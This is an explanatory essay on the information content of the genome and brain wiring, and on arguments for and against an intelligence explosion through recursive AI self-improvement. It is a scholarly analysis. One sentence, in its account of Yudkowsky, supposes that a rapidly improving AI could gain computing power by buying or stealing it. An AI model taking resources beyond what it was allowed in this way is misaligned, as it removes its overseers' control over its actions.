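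Mitchell and Cheney argue that DNA directly encodes only affinities, which are how readily particular molecules bind to particular sequences. Together, the affinities act like the weights of a network in which genes raise and lower one another's activity. Mitchell and Cheney illustrate this with a picture that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball, representing a cell, rolls down a landscape into one of several valleys, which represent the possible cell types. Underneath, ropes tied to pegs pull the surface into shape. Each peg is a gene, every valley depends on many ropes, and a single gene pulls at many points, so no one can read the landscape one gene at a time.

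Breeders can change one trait without changing the averages of others, by selecting for combinations of many variants that each have a small effect. Similarly, users of programs that generate faces can change a face's age or add glasses by moving in the right direction among the latent variables. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that such separable directions arise when environmental conditions vary independently over evolutionary time. On their account, people can rewrite a genome to some extent without being able to read it. They have to try combinations and keep the ones that work, and breeding limits them to variants that already exist.

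Trinity College Dublin's *Unlocking nature's code* (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Trends in Genetics*. The paper warns against using the latest technology as a metaphor for biology and lists ways in which its own metaphor fails. For instance, an embryo builds its decoder as it develops, while an artificial network's decoder is complete before it produces anything. These failures don't affect the size argument, since the paper too describes the genome as an information bottleneck.

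### What physics and the cell supply

A short list of latent variables is useless without its decoder, and the decoder might be large. Mitchell and Cheney say that the genome doesn't have to specify physics and chemistry, and that the fertilised egg also inherits proteins and DNA packaged in a particular way. Jose (2018) argues that inherited information includes assemblies of molecules that don't depend on the DNA sequence. In the earlier inequality, K(B) ≤ K(g) + K(m), all of this is part of m, and K(m) has to be small for Kurzweil's argument to work.

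The usual reply is that very different brains share most of m. Mice, octopuses and humans develop under the same physics, and the basic machinery of cells varies much less than brains do. Mitchell and Cheney add that the previous generation's DNA directed how the egg's contents were made. In a rough test in 2001, a cow gave birth to a calf grown from a cow's egg containing the nucleus of a cell from a gaur, a wild Asian ox. The calf was evidently a gaur, although it died within days and such transfers generally fail between distant species.

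This reply shows that the differences between brains come mostly from DNA, but it doesn't show that the part they share is small. Someone building a brain from scratch needs the shared part too, so for them the constant in the invariance theorem matters. Here the constant is the length of a program that does the cell's work, and it could be longer than a single genome of 50 million bytes.

A program that simulates an egg from the physics of its electrons and nuclei may be fairly short, though it would be far too slow to run. The equations fit on a page, but the program also needs the egg's starting state. As an illustration, suppose this means giving the amounts of 10,000 kinds of molecule in each of 1,000 regions of the cell, at 10 bits each. That takes 12.5 million bytes, about the same as Kurzweil's lowest figure for the brain.

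A program that runs in reasonable time has to replace the physics with something faster, and the replacements take up space. AlphaFold replaces one piece, protein folding, with roughly 90 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 360 million bytes, several times Kurzweil's 2010 figure for the whole compressed genome. A shorter description may well exist, since the weights were produced from a training recipe and a database of known structures. A growing brain also involves binding, signalling and forces between cells, which would need replacements too, and nobody has a good estimate of the total size.

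A builder might skip the embryo and write rules for how fibres grow, as in the fly model, or rules for learning. The program could then be shorter than the genome, much of which serves livers, bones and the upkeep of cells. It could also be longer, because the theorem limits the difference only by the same unknown constant. The length of the genome is therefore a rough guide to the length of such a program, but not a limit on it.

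### Seeds and chosen features

A related objection is that DNA may be like the seed in a computer game. *Minecraft* uses procedural generation to produce an enormous landscape from a 64-bit seed. If DNA works the same way, perhaps we can't infer anything from its length about how intricate a brain's design can be.

A seed can produce an intricate landscape, but getting a particular feature is much harder, because generating the landscape doesn't save any bits on a feature chosen in advance. Suppose someone wants a specific arrangement of blocks at a specific place, and it takes 100 bits to describe. If different seeds give effectively random results, each has a 1 in 2^100 chance of producing the arrangement, so finding one that does means searching about 2^100 seeds. At a billion seeds a second, that takes about 40 trillion years. If seeds are limited to 64 bits, there are only 2^64 of them,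 and the chance that any of them works is about 1 in 2^36, or one in 69 billion.

Features that the generator produces all the time, such as hills and caves, are an exception. They take up no room in the seed because the generator's code already provides for them, much as physics and the cell provide for protein folding. A generator can also build something that learns, but the new information it takes in comes from the world.

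Inborn behaviour depends on many features of the chosen kind. Some connection in the brain, for example, makes a starving animal burn less energy to keep warm. Chemistry doesn't favour that connection over thousands of similar ones that would be useless or fatal, so the animal's DNA has to specify it somehow. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, plus the DNA that regulates them, for the whole body, and this limits how many such features a person can be born with. The limit holds even though nobody can read these features off the DNA sequence. To find the DNA behind any one of them, biologists have to alter something and measure what else changes, as they did with RHEB.

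## The views for and against self-improvement that builds on itself

Even if a person or machine improves the design of a mind, the next improvement may not be easier, and we can't tell from the size of the design whether it will be. A system could run out of ways to improve its design even if that design is small and readable. Trial and error could also improve a system whose design nobody can read, as breeding has done with farm animals.

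### Good's argument

The best-known argument that improvements would build on each other comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
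2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Step 3 follows from the definition, but the definition doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Good believed that building one would require a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought, and he expected such a machine to be built by 2000.

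Step 4 has a gap, which the philosopher David Chalmers partly fills. He argues that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design something better than people's best work, then it can design something better than itself. That gives one improvement. Further improvements require each new machine to be a better designer than the last by a large enough margin, and Good doesn't argue that it would be.

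He also compares the machine with individual people, but modern AI systems are built by large organisations, using tools and knowledge that took generations to accumulate. A machine could be a better designer than any individual but a worse one than the organisation that made it.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument with three levels of ability. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that it will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. All three premises assume that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the next system, stops capable designers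 from using their abilities.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise depends on people reaching AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning would be extendible, and the development of large language models so far supports his view, since developers have repeatedly made them more capable by improving the algorithms and extending the training. But developers spent far more on computing power each time, so this success doesn't show that more capable systems are cheaper to improve.

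The third premise rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in ability brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design. Let G(x) be the design ability of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest design ability among the systems that x could create. The thesis states that whenever a is a better designer than b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own design ability, where δ is greater than 1. By the inequality, the best system that system can build is at least δ times as good as the best that people can build, so it has at least δ² times human design ability. After n generations, design ability is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, it passes a hundred times the human level by the 49th generation.

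If the thesis fails, the same process can produce little improvement. Chalmers describes a case where a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then a 2.5 percent gain, and so on. Even an endless series of these improvements produces a total gain of only about 21 percent.

Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also concedes that the result depends on how one measures ability. If ability grows as δⁿ on one scale, it grows linearly on a logarithmic scale, where each generation's percentage gain is smaller than the last. So the argument is interesting only if the scale matches what people ordinarily mean by a large difference in intelligence.

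Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it doesn't show that large returns continue. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid this confusion by stating the thesis entirely in terms of design ability, as in the inequality above. But then the example no longer supports the thesis, since Turing's computers couldn't design anything.

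### What evolution left fixed in people

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expects an AI to grow much faster than human civilisation has, because it could get higher returns on "cognitive reinvestment". These returns are the extra ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. People have built on their own advances for thousands of years, from agriculture to science and computers, but they could never use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms of their neural circuits, whereas an AI could change its equivalents of all three.

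Yudkowsky illustrates the range of possible outcomes with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k might be about 2.3. He says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent, and only wants to start from a simple process. He adds that the physicists understood uranium far better than anyone understands how hard minds are to improve.

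If k for minds is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In one version, returns grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work give a first return of 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, machine intelligence gradually speeds up the world economy. If k is well above 1, the first AI to get sustained returns improves very quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power.

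Yudkowsky's evidence for a high k comes partly from human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* greatly improved cognition, and so did the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, which didn't take ten times as long. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also concerns how much natural selection achieved in a given time, and a system redesigning itself might face a very different curve.

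Later AI systems have weakened two parts of Yudkowsky's account. Most of a large language model's ability is in its weights, and nobody can rewrite billions of weights by hand the way a programmer rewrites a program. A major improvement usually takes a new training run, which for the largest models lasts weeks or months in a data centre. This makes repeated self-improvement slower, but not impossible. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that could predict protein structures only after it had used up its easiest self-improvements. AlphaFold, a specialised program designed by people, largely managed this in 2020, so the skill did not require a general intelligence.

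### Whether intelligence can be general

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year.

Chollet begins with the No Free Lunch theorems, under which no problem-solver beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human", just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

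Yudkowsky replies that we don't live among all possible problems. He uses the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 percent works well for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, that makes 5/6. The rule soon learns the bias of any coin, so it is more general than the fixed rule. But it never notices a pattern such as heads, tails, heads, tails, which a person sees almost at once. In a world with regularities, some learners really are more general than others, and people could walk on the Moon although none of their ancestors had. This reply succeeds, and Salamon and colleagues had read the theorems in much the same way.

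### Body, upbringing and culture

Chollet also argues, independently of the theorems, that intelligence develops only together with a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known a few thousand words and no writing, and would have had little chance to use the gift. Chollet compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

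Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience, but he sees no reason to think it needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with the rules but no human games, played against itself for three days, and became far stronger than any human. He adds that isolated children are poor evidence of how much information culture supplies, because human children have always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure to store in the genes what a child could learn from its family.

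AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests, because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. A program can generate as much experience of Go as it needs, which isn't possible in medicine or engineering. Large language models are a better test, and they support Chollet on one point, since they get most of their abilities from what people have written. But they also weaken his argument, because a model doesn't need a human childhood to absorb human culture. It takes in more text during one training run than a person could read in many lifetimes, and every copy of the model then has what it learned.

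Chollet also observes that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world or solve every outstanding problem. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences among them are weak evidence of what other designs could do. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who studied the cleverest chimpanzees could conclude that no human would ever build a rocket. This rules out treating human geniuses as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how far a machine could surpass them.

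### Accumulated knowledge and tools

Chollet addresses the gap in Good's argument between what one person can do and what many can do together. "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI," he writes. He expects that an AI, like a single human, will be unable to develop an AI greater than itself, because doing so takes a whole society with its books, computers and science.

The economist Robin Hanson had defended a related view in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson held that ability comes mostly from a large stock of accumulated knowledge and tools, and much less from any single design, so no one insight would put one machine far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson the position that k is slightly above 1, though he notes that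 Hanson hadn't confirmed this. In that position, the whole world economy keeps contributing most of the progress in AI, and no single system adds more than a tiny fraction.

Hanson also predicts fast change. According to Yudkowsky, he expected the world economy to reach a point where it doubled in a month to a year. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself.

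In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) clarify Hanson's point by distinguishing intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. A modern engineer can do far more than an equally intelligent person could in the Stone Age, entirely because of techne. So even if an AI could raise its own intelligence, much of what it could do would depend on tools that it would still have to acquire or build.

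Yudkowsky answers that people are bad at combining their efforts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with four chess masters leading them. Talking is a slow way to connect brains, so an AI with a thousandth of humanity's total brainpower might still outperform humanity at a task. But Kasparov had himself learned from centuries of other people's chess, so the game shows that crowds coordinate poorly, not that accumulated knowledge has little value.

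Large language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Their core code is short and fairly general, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Nearly all the knowledge in them comes from the writing of millions of people, as Hanson would have expected. But a developer can copy all of it to a new machine in hours, while a new human has to start learning from nothing. This removes much of the delay that the need for accumulated knowledge would otherwise cause.

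Chollet's stronger claim, that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, now looks doubtful. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed most of this speed-up to AI assistance, though with substantial uncertainty. If METR is right, extra thinking and coding do speed up the design of AI. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

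### Friction and harder ideas

Chollet's last main argument is that progress makes further progress harder. As a field grows, researchers need longer training, specialise more narrowly and find it harder to coordinate. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He claims that self-improving systems in general meet bottlenecks and diminishing returns and "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice".

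This is false as a claim about all systems, and Yudkowsky refutes it by pointing to world GDP, which has grown exponentially for a long time. But the economy also had ever more workers and capital, so it could have grown this way even if each hour of research achieved less than the one before. Yudkowsky largely agrees with Chollet about recent science. He blames human bureaucracies and human brains too small to hold all that is known, and doesn't expect a single machine to have those problems.

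Thorstad makes the argument about friction more carefully. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put more and more people and money into research. Research productivity in the field fell by a factor of eighteen over that period.

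Thorstad argues that the decline would affect machines as well as human researchers, because its main cause is that the easy discoveries have already been made. He allows that machines could cope better with another cause, the growing body of knowledge.

The best reply is that research effort can grow fast enough to make up for falling productivity, as it did with Moore's law. If AI systems do the research, each improvement can also increase the effort available for the next, by making the researchers better, faster or more numerous. Thorstad notes that some of his opponents' models already include diminishing research productivity. His evidence therefore doesn't show that self-improvement would fizzle, but it does mean that anyone who predicts an explosion has to argue that research effort would grow faster than the problems get harder.

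Thorstad makes this criticism of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the intelligence explosion to a wide audience. Bostrom treats the rate of progress as the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further progress. He argues that this difficulty falls as systems improve, based on the assumption that computing power had been doubling with roughly constant effort. The figures for Moore's law contradict this assumption.

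Thorstad also argues that ability grows more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

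This evidence partly depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers had warned. In chess and Go, the survey used Elo ratings, in which each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This objection doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts. Thorstad invites his opponents to name plausible measures that grow exponentially, and says they haven't yet done so.

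Thorstad disputes an extreme claim, that intelligence will grow ever faster through several orders of magnitude. He notes that rapid growth often levels off, citing a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026. Steady exponential growth may also be too slow to count as an explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take about twenty. Thorstad considers that too slow, but it would fit within the decades that Chalmers allows. Much of Thorstad's case is therefore compatible with a slower version of Chalmers's prediction, although Thorstad also thinks the evidence for proportional returns is too weak to support that version.

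### Training, hardware and testing

A process that depends on many parts can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow. If a fraction r of the work stays at its old speed and the rest runs s times faster, the whole runs

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

times faster. Thorstad gives the example of speeding up nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes. However fast those become, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. He expects chip factories, mining and power generation to hold back self-improvement in the same way, since nobody can make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight.

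Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks. His example is that the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. He accepts that some of the loss would remain. His rough guess in the MIRI reply is that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology, their progress might speed up only fifty times. In the formula, this means that a little under 2 percent of the work stays slow, compared with 10 percent in Thorstad's example. Both men can use the same formula, but they disagree about this fraction, which neither has measured.

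Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, raised a similar objection in 2026, telling Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" generating better and better AIs by itself is nonsense. He said that computer systems that refine themselves from feedback have existed for decades, in evolutionary computation and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. To improve itself recursively, he said, a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself "exhaustively in real world settings".

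This requirement is too strict if taken literally. A system can make real gains on the same hardware by finding a better training method. A system called A-Evolve-Training did this on a small scale in 2026. Over four rounds, it tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion weights, used the results to choose its next experiments, and modestly raised the model's benchmark scores. The system also doesn't have to do everything alone, since people can build the chips and run the tests while AI speeds up the rest.

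Bentley's objection is much stronger as a claim about how long such gains could last. Four rounds of modest improvement don't show that a hundred would work. Without better hardware, a system can only get more out of the computing power it has, and there is a limit to how much. Testing may be even harder to speed up. A drug trial can't run faster than the disease progresses, and a system that checks itself only on benchmarks may learn to exploit their weaknesses. *The Last AI Built by Humans* concedes that developing and testing each new model could cost more than the improvement is worth.

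### What the "self" is

In 2015, Yampolskiy asked what "self" refers to if each generation replaces most of the system's source code. He resolved this by dropping the word and describing the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, asks what exactly is improving itself when people, data and machines all contribute to a better model. He is concerned about where new input comes from, because groups of AI agents are usually copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only noise.

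Salvaggio thinks recent gains in coding and mathematics are narrower than they look. Developers got many of them by training models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcing whatever led to a correct answer. Much of AI research has no such check. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and had to plan the experiments, run them and interpret the results. The papers' human authors then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest. They didn't respond properly to feedback, and they kept following approaches that had plainly failed.

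Supporters can reply that the argument doesn't require a single system that redesigns itself. Chalmers's inequality applies to any chain of designers in which each creates the next, and a designer could be a company of people and machines. Yudkowsky says it matters little whether a hundred agents or one do the work, as long as the result looks like coherent pursuit of a goal. The experiment tested models from mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

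But if the designer is a mixed team, only the machines improve from one round to the next, so people become the slow fraction in the formula. If people have to choose every research question and judge every result, their share could easily exceed 2 percent of the work, even if the machines do the rest in no time. The experiment suggests that machines couldn't yet take over these jobs in 2026. In Chalmers's terms, it raises doubts about how well an AI's ability to write code correlates with the other abilities that research requires.

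In the Harvard Gazette, Jonathan Zittrain describes how people draw opposite conclusions from the same systems. Some consider language models pattern-matchers, poorly suited to conceptual leaps. Others think the models already have enough human ideas to work with, and can quickly build and evaluate systems unlike themselves. On the second view, a machine might need less originality than Salvaggio thinks, because it could try many borrowed ideas and keep the ones that work, though it would still need a reliable way to tell which ones do.

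### Questions on which the two sides part

Two of the disagreements are about logic. A machine could be a better designer than any person without being a better designer than the organisation that built it, so Good's argument needs a stronger premise about the first machine. And whether growth counts as an explosion depends on the scale used to measure it. A forecast of how long a given research project will take, for example, is easier to test than one about multiples of human intelligence.

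The rest are questions of fact:

- Does a better designer produce a proportionally better successor, and for how many generations? At 10 percent a generation, Chalmers would need about fifty for a hundredfold gain.
- Does research effort grow faster than good ideas get harder to find once AI systems supply much of the effort?
- What share of the work can't be sped up, counting chips, experiments and human judgment?
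- Does skill at tasks with automatic checks carry over to choosing questions and recognising a failed approach?
- How much must each new version learn from people or from the world, and how quickly can it do so?

The two sides also disagree about whether a machine can build something more capable than itself. Chalmers and Yudkowsky think it can, while Chollet denies that any single AI could do it alone. The mathematician John von Neumann thought it was possible only above a threshold of complexity, below which machines could produce only simpler ones.

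## How many bits the design of a brain takes

Kurzweil and his critics disagreed about what the genome's size implies, but the size itself also needs a careful count, because much human DNA may do nothing and much of the rest serves other organs. The number of bits needed to describe the brain's wiring depends on how the wiring is encoded.

### The genome as a plain list

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair carries only as much information as one DNA letter, because each letter has only one possible partner on the opposite strand. At 2 bits per pair, the genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most cells hold two copies of the genome, one from each parent. The copies differ at roughly one position in a thousand, so listing the differences adds only about 5 megabytes.

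Compression programs written specially for DNA shorten a human genome by only about a fifth, whereas Kurzweil assumed in 2010 that it could be compressed 16 to 1. If the brain's design is much smaller than the genome's uncompressed 775 megabytes, the main reason is that most of the genome's letters don't matter to the design.

The length of a genome is a poor guide to the complexity of the animal it produces. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. Its genome holds about 30 gigabytes, yet its brain is much simpler than ours.

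### How much of the DNA is functional

The usual figure for the functional part of the genome comes from *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014), which counts DNA as functional if natural selection currently removes harmful changes to it. To find such DNA, the researchers compared the genomes of pairs of mammals and looked at mutations that insert or delete letters. In DNA that does nothing, these mutations land more or less at random, so the lengths of the unbroken stretches between them follow a predictable pattern. The researchers found far more long unbroken stretches than chance would produce.

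Two species share less functional DNA when their DNA has diverged further. Humans share about 111 million base pairs of it with horses, but only about 69 million with mice, whose DNA has diverged further from ours. Rands and colleagues infer that functional DNA outside the protein-coding genes turns over, with half of today's amount gained or lost in about 130 million years. Extrapolating to the present, they estimate that 8.2 percent of the human genome is functional (range 7.1 to 9.2 percent). At 2 bits per base pair, that is about 64 megabytes (range 55 to 71). They warn that this total is too high if they have overestimated the rate of turnover.

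Other estimates differ partly because they define "functional" differently:

- **Similar across mammals.** *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared humans with 33 other mammals in 2010 and found that about 7 percent of the genome had changed less than expected. That is 54 megabytes, in 1.35 million separate stretches. The method tends to miss DNA that became functional recently. A list of where the stretches lie would take about 4 megabytes more.
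- **Harmful to change in humans.** Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used differences between living people. Harmful mutations tend to stay rare, so an excess of rare variants is a sign of selection. They infer that about 7 to 9 percent of mutations outside the protein-coding DNA are harmful, counting effects on reproduction as small as one part in 100,000. With the coding DNA added, this comes to roughly 60 to 77 megabytes.
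- **Biochemically active.** The ENCODE project, a large effort to catalogue working DNA, assigned a possible function to about 80 percent of the genome, or 620 megabytes. It counted DNA that cells copy into RNA or that particular proteins attach to. *Evidence for widespread existence of functional novel and non-canonical human transcripts* notes that such activity doesn't prove that the DNA makes any difference to the cell or the organism.

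Di and colleagues also report an estimate of 10.7 percent from 240 mammals, or 83 megabytes. Their own work is a preprint, but it supports the figure from Rands and colleagues with a largely separate method, which uses variation within one species and a different kind of mutation. *Genome-wide selection inference at short tandem repeats*, from December 2025, still treats the share of noncoding DNA under selection as unknown and tries values from 5 to 30 percent. Thirty percent would be about 230 megabytes.

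Even in functional DNA, a letter may hold less than 2 bits. In protein-coding DNA, for example, six of the 64 possible triplets code for the amino acid leucine, so a triplet that has to code for leucine holds log₂(64/6), or about 3.4 bits, instead of 6. The estimate could also be too low, because DNA with no detectable selection at any one position could still hold a good deal of information in total. The 64 megabytes is thus a reasonable central estimate, but not a strict upper or lower limit.

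### The brain's share

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the functional DNA specifies the brain's design. Most protein-coding genes are active somewhere in the brain, but that doesn't mean they all specify its wiring. For example, the genes for getting energy from sugar are active in both neurons and liver cells. A neuron would die without them, but they don't determine which neurons it connects to. Genes active outside the brain can also affect its wiring. The thyroid gland, in the neck, makes a hormone that a baby's brain needs to develop normally.

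The share is also smaller if the builder already has working cells and needs only the additional rules for the brain. Half of the 64 megabytes would be 32 megabytes, but one-half is a guess, the same one Kurzweil and Nielsen made.

The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees gives a rough idea of how much information it takes to turn one ape's brain into another's. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Nielsen counts 125 million base pairs that differ, or 31 megabytes. Most of them presumably do nothing. If 8.2 percent are functional, the functional differences take up about 2.6 megabytes for the whole body. The real number may be lower, since selection tends to remove changes from functional DNA. This estimate leaves out the part of the brain's design that both species share, which would be most of it.

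### A check from evolution

All the functional information in a genome had to accumulate through natural selection, which works at a limited rate. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove an upper limit on that rate. They compare evolution under selection with evolution by mutation and chance alone. If a genome g has probability ψ(g) with selection and φ(g) without it, the information that selection has put into the genome is

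D = Σ ψ(g) log₂( ψ(g) / φ(g) ),

where the sum runs over all possible genomes. If selection fixes the letter at n positions and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits. This suits the question better than Kolmogorov complexity does, because a long stretch of meaningless random DNA has a high Kolmogorov complexity but adds nothing to D.

Selection needs some individuals to have more offspring than others. Hledík and colleagues measure this variation by a cost,

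C = Σ x w log₂ w,

where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is its average number of offspring relative to the population's. The information gained per generation, averaged over the possible courses of evolution, can't exceed kNC. Here N is the population size, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents.

For humans they take N, the effective population size, as 10,000. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. With a cost of 0.03, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that is 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, about a tenth of the raw genome.

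Hledík and colleagues consider it unlikely that evolution came close to this limit. Selection reaches the limit only when its effect on each position is weak. Very strong selection gains as little as one bit per unit of cost, whereas weak selection can gain N bits. If all selection had been that strong, the same million generations would have produced only tens of thousands of bits. Conditions also change, and selection can reverse its earlier changes.

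A million human generations is about 25 million years, but the genome is the product of a much longer history, so the limit hardly restricts its total content. The limit is more useful for recent changes. About 250,000 generations have passed since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. At 600 bits per generation, selection could have added at most 19 megabytes in that time, well above the estimated 2.6 megabytes of functional difference.

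Selection also has to maintain what it has built, because mutations keep damaging it. Early work suggested that a species could maintain about 1/μ functional positions, where μ is the chance that a given position mutates in one generation. In humans μ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the limit would be about 80 million positions, or 20 megabytes. That is less than a third of the estimate from Rands and colleagues.

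Later work showed that species can exceed this limit, especially if they reproduce sexually, which reshuffles the parents' DNA. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions, each of which could hold a good or a bad variant. Selection was so weak that each position held only about 0.09 bits, but together the positions held 88 bits, and maintaining them took very little selection overall. Nobody has proved a general limit on how much information selection can maintain. The evolutionary check is therefore compatible with a functional genome of tens of megabytes, but it can't confirm that size.

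### The wiring of the cortex

Counts of the wiring often start with the cortex. Koulakov, in *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, assumes N = 10¹⁰ neurons with s = 10⁴ synapses each. To name one target among 10¹⁰ neurons takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits, so the whole list takes

N × s × log₂ N ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 400 terabytes. This is over 500,000 times the size of the raw genome.

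Zador counts the whole brain, with 10¹¹ neurons but only 10³ synapses each, and gets almost the same total, 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He says the genome falls short of this by a factor of at least a million, but his numbers give a factor of about 600,000.

The choice of format matters more than these assumptions do. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) first uses a table with a yes or no for every possible pair of units, which takes 10²² bits, though nearly all the entries would be "no". It then lists only each unit's neighbours, which takes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits at 64 bits per neighbour. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, describes further options, such as recording each synapse's location and size, and notes that published counts of neurons and synapses vary widely.

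Koulakov's list is longer than necessary because it records each neuron's 10,000 targets in a particular order, which doesn't affect the wiring. Leaving out the order saves about 12 bits per synapse and reduces the total to roughly 270 terabytes.

Neurons also connect mostly to others nearby. If, for example, each neuron's 10,000 targets were all among the nearest million neurons, specifying a synapse would take about 8 bits, and specifying the whole cortex about 100 terabytes. Growth follows rules that would shorten the description much further, but using them means describing how the wiring forms instead of listing the connections.

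### The strength of each synapse

The list so far gives only where the connections go. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much information the strength of a synapse can hold. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small bumps on the branches where a neuron receives its signals. The larger the spine's head, the stronger the synapse.

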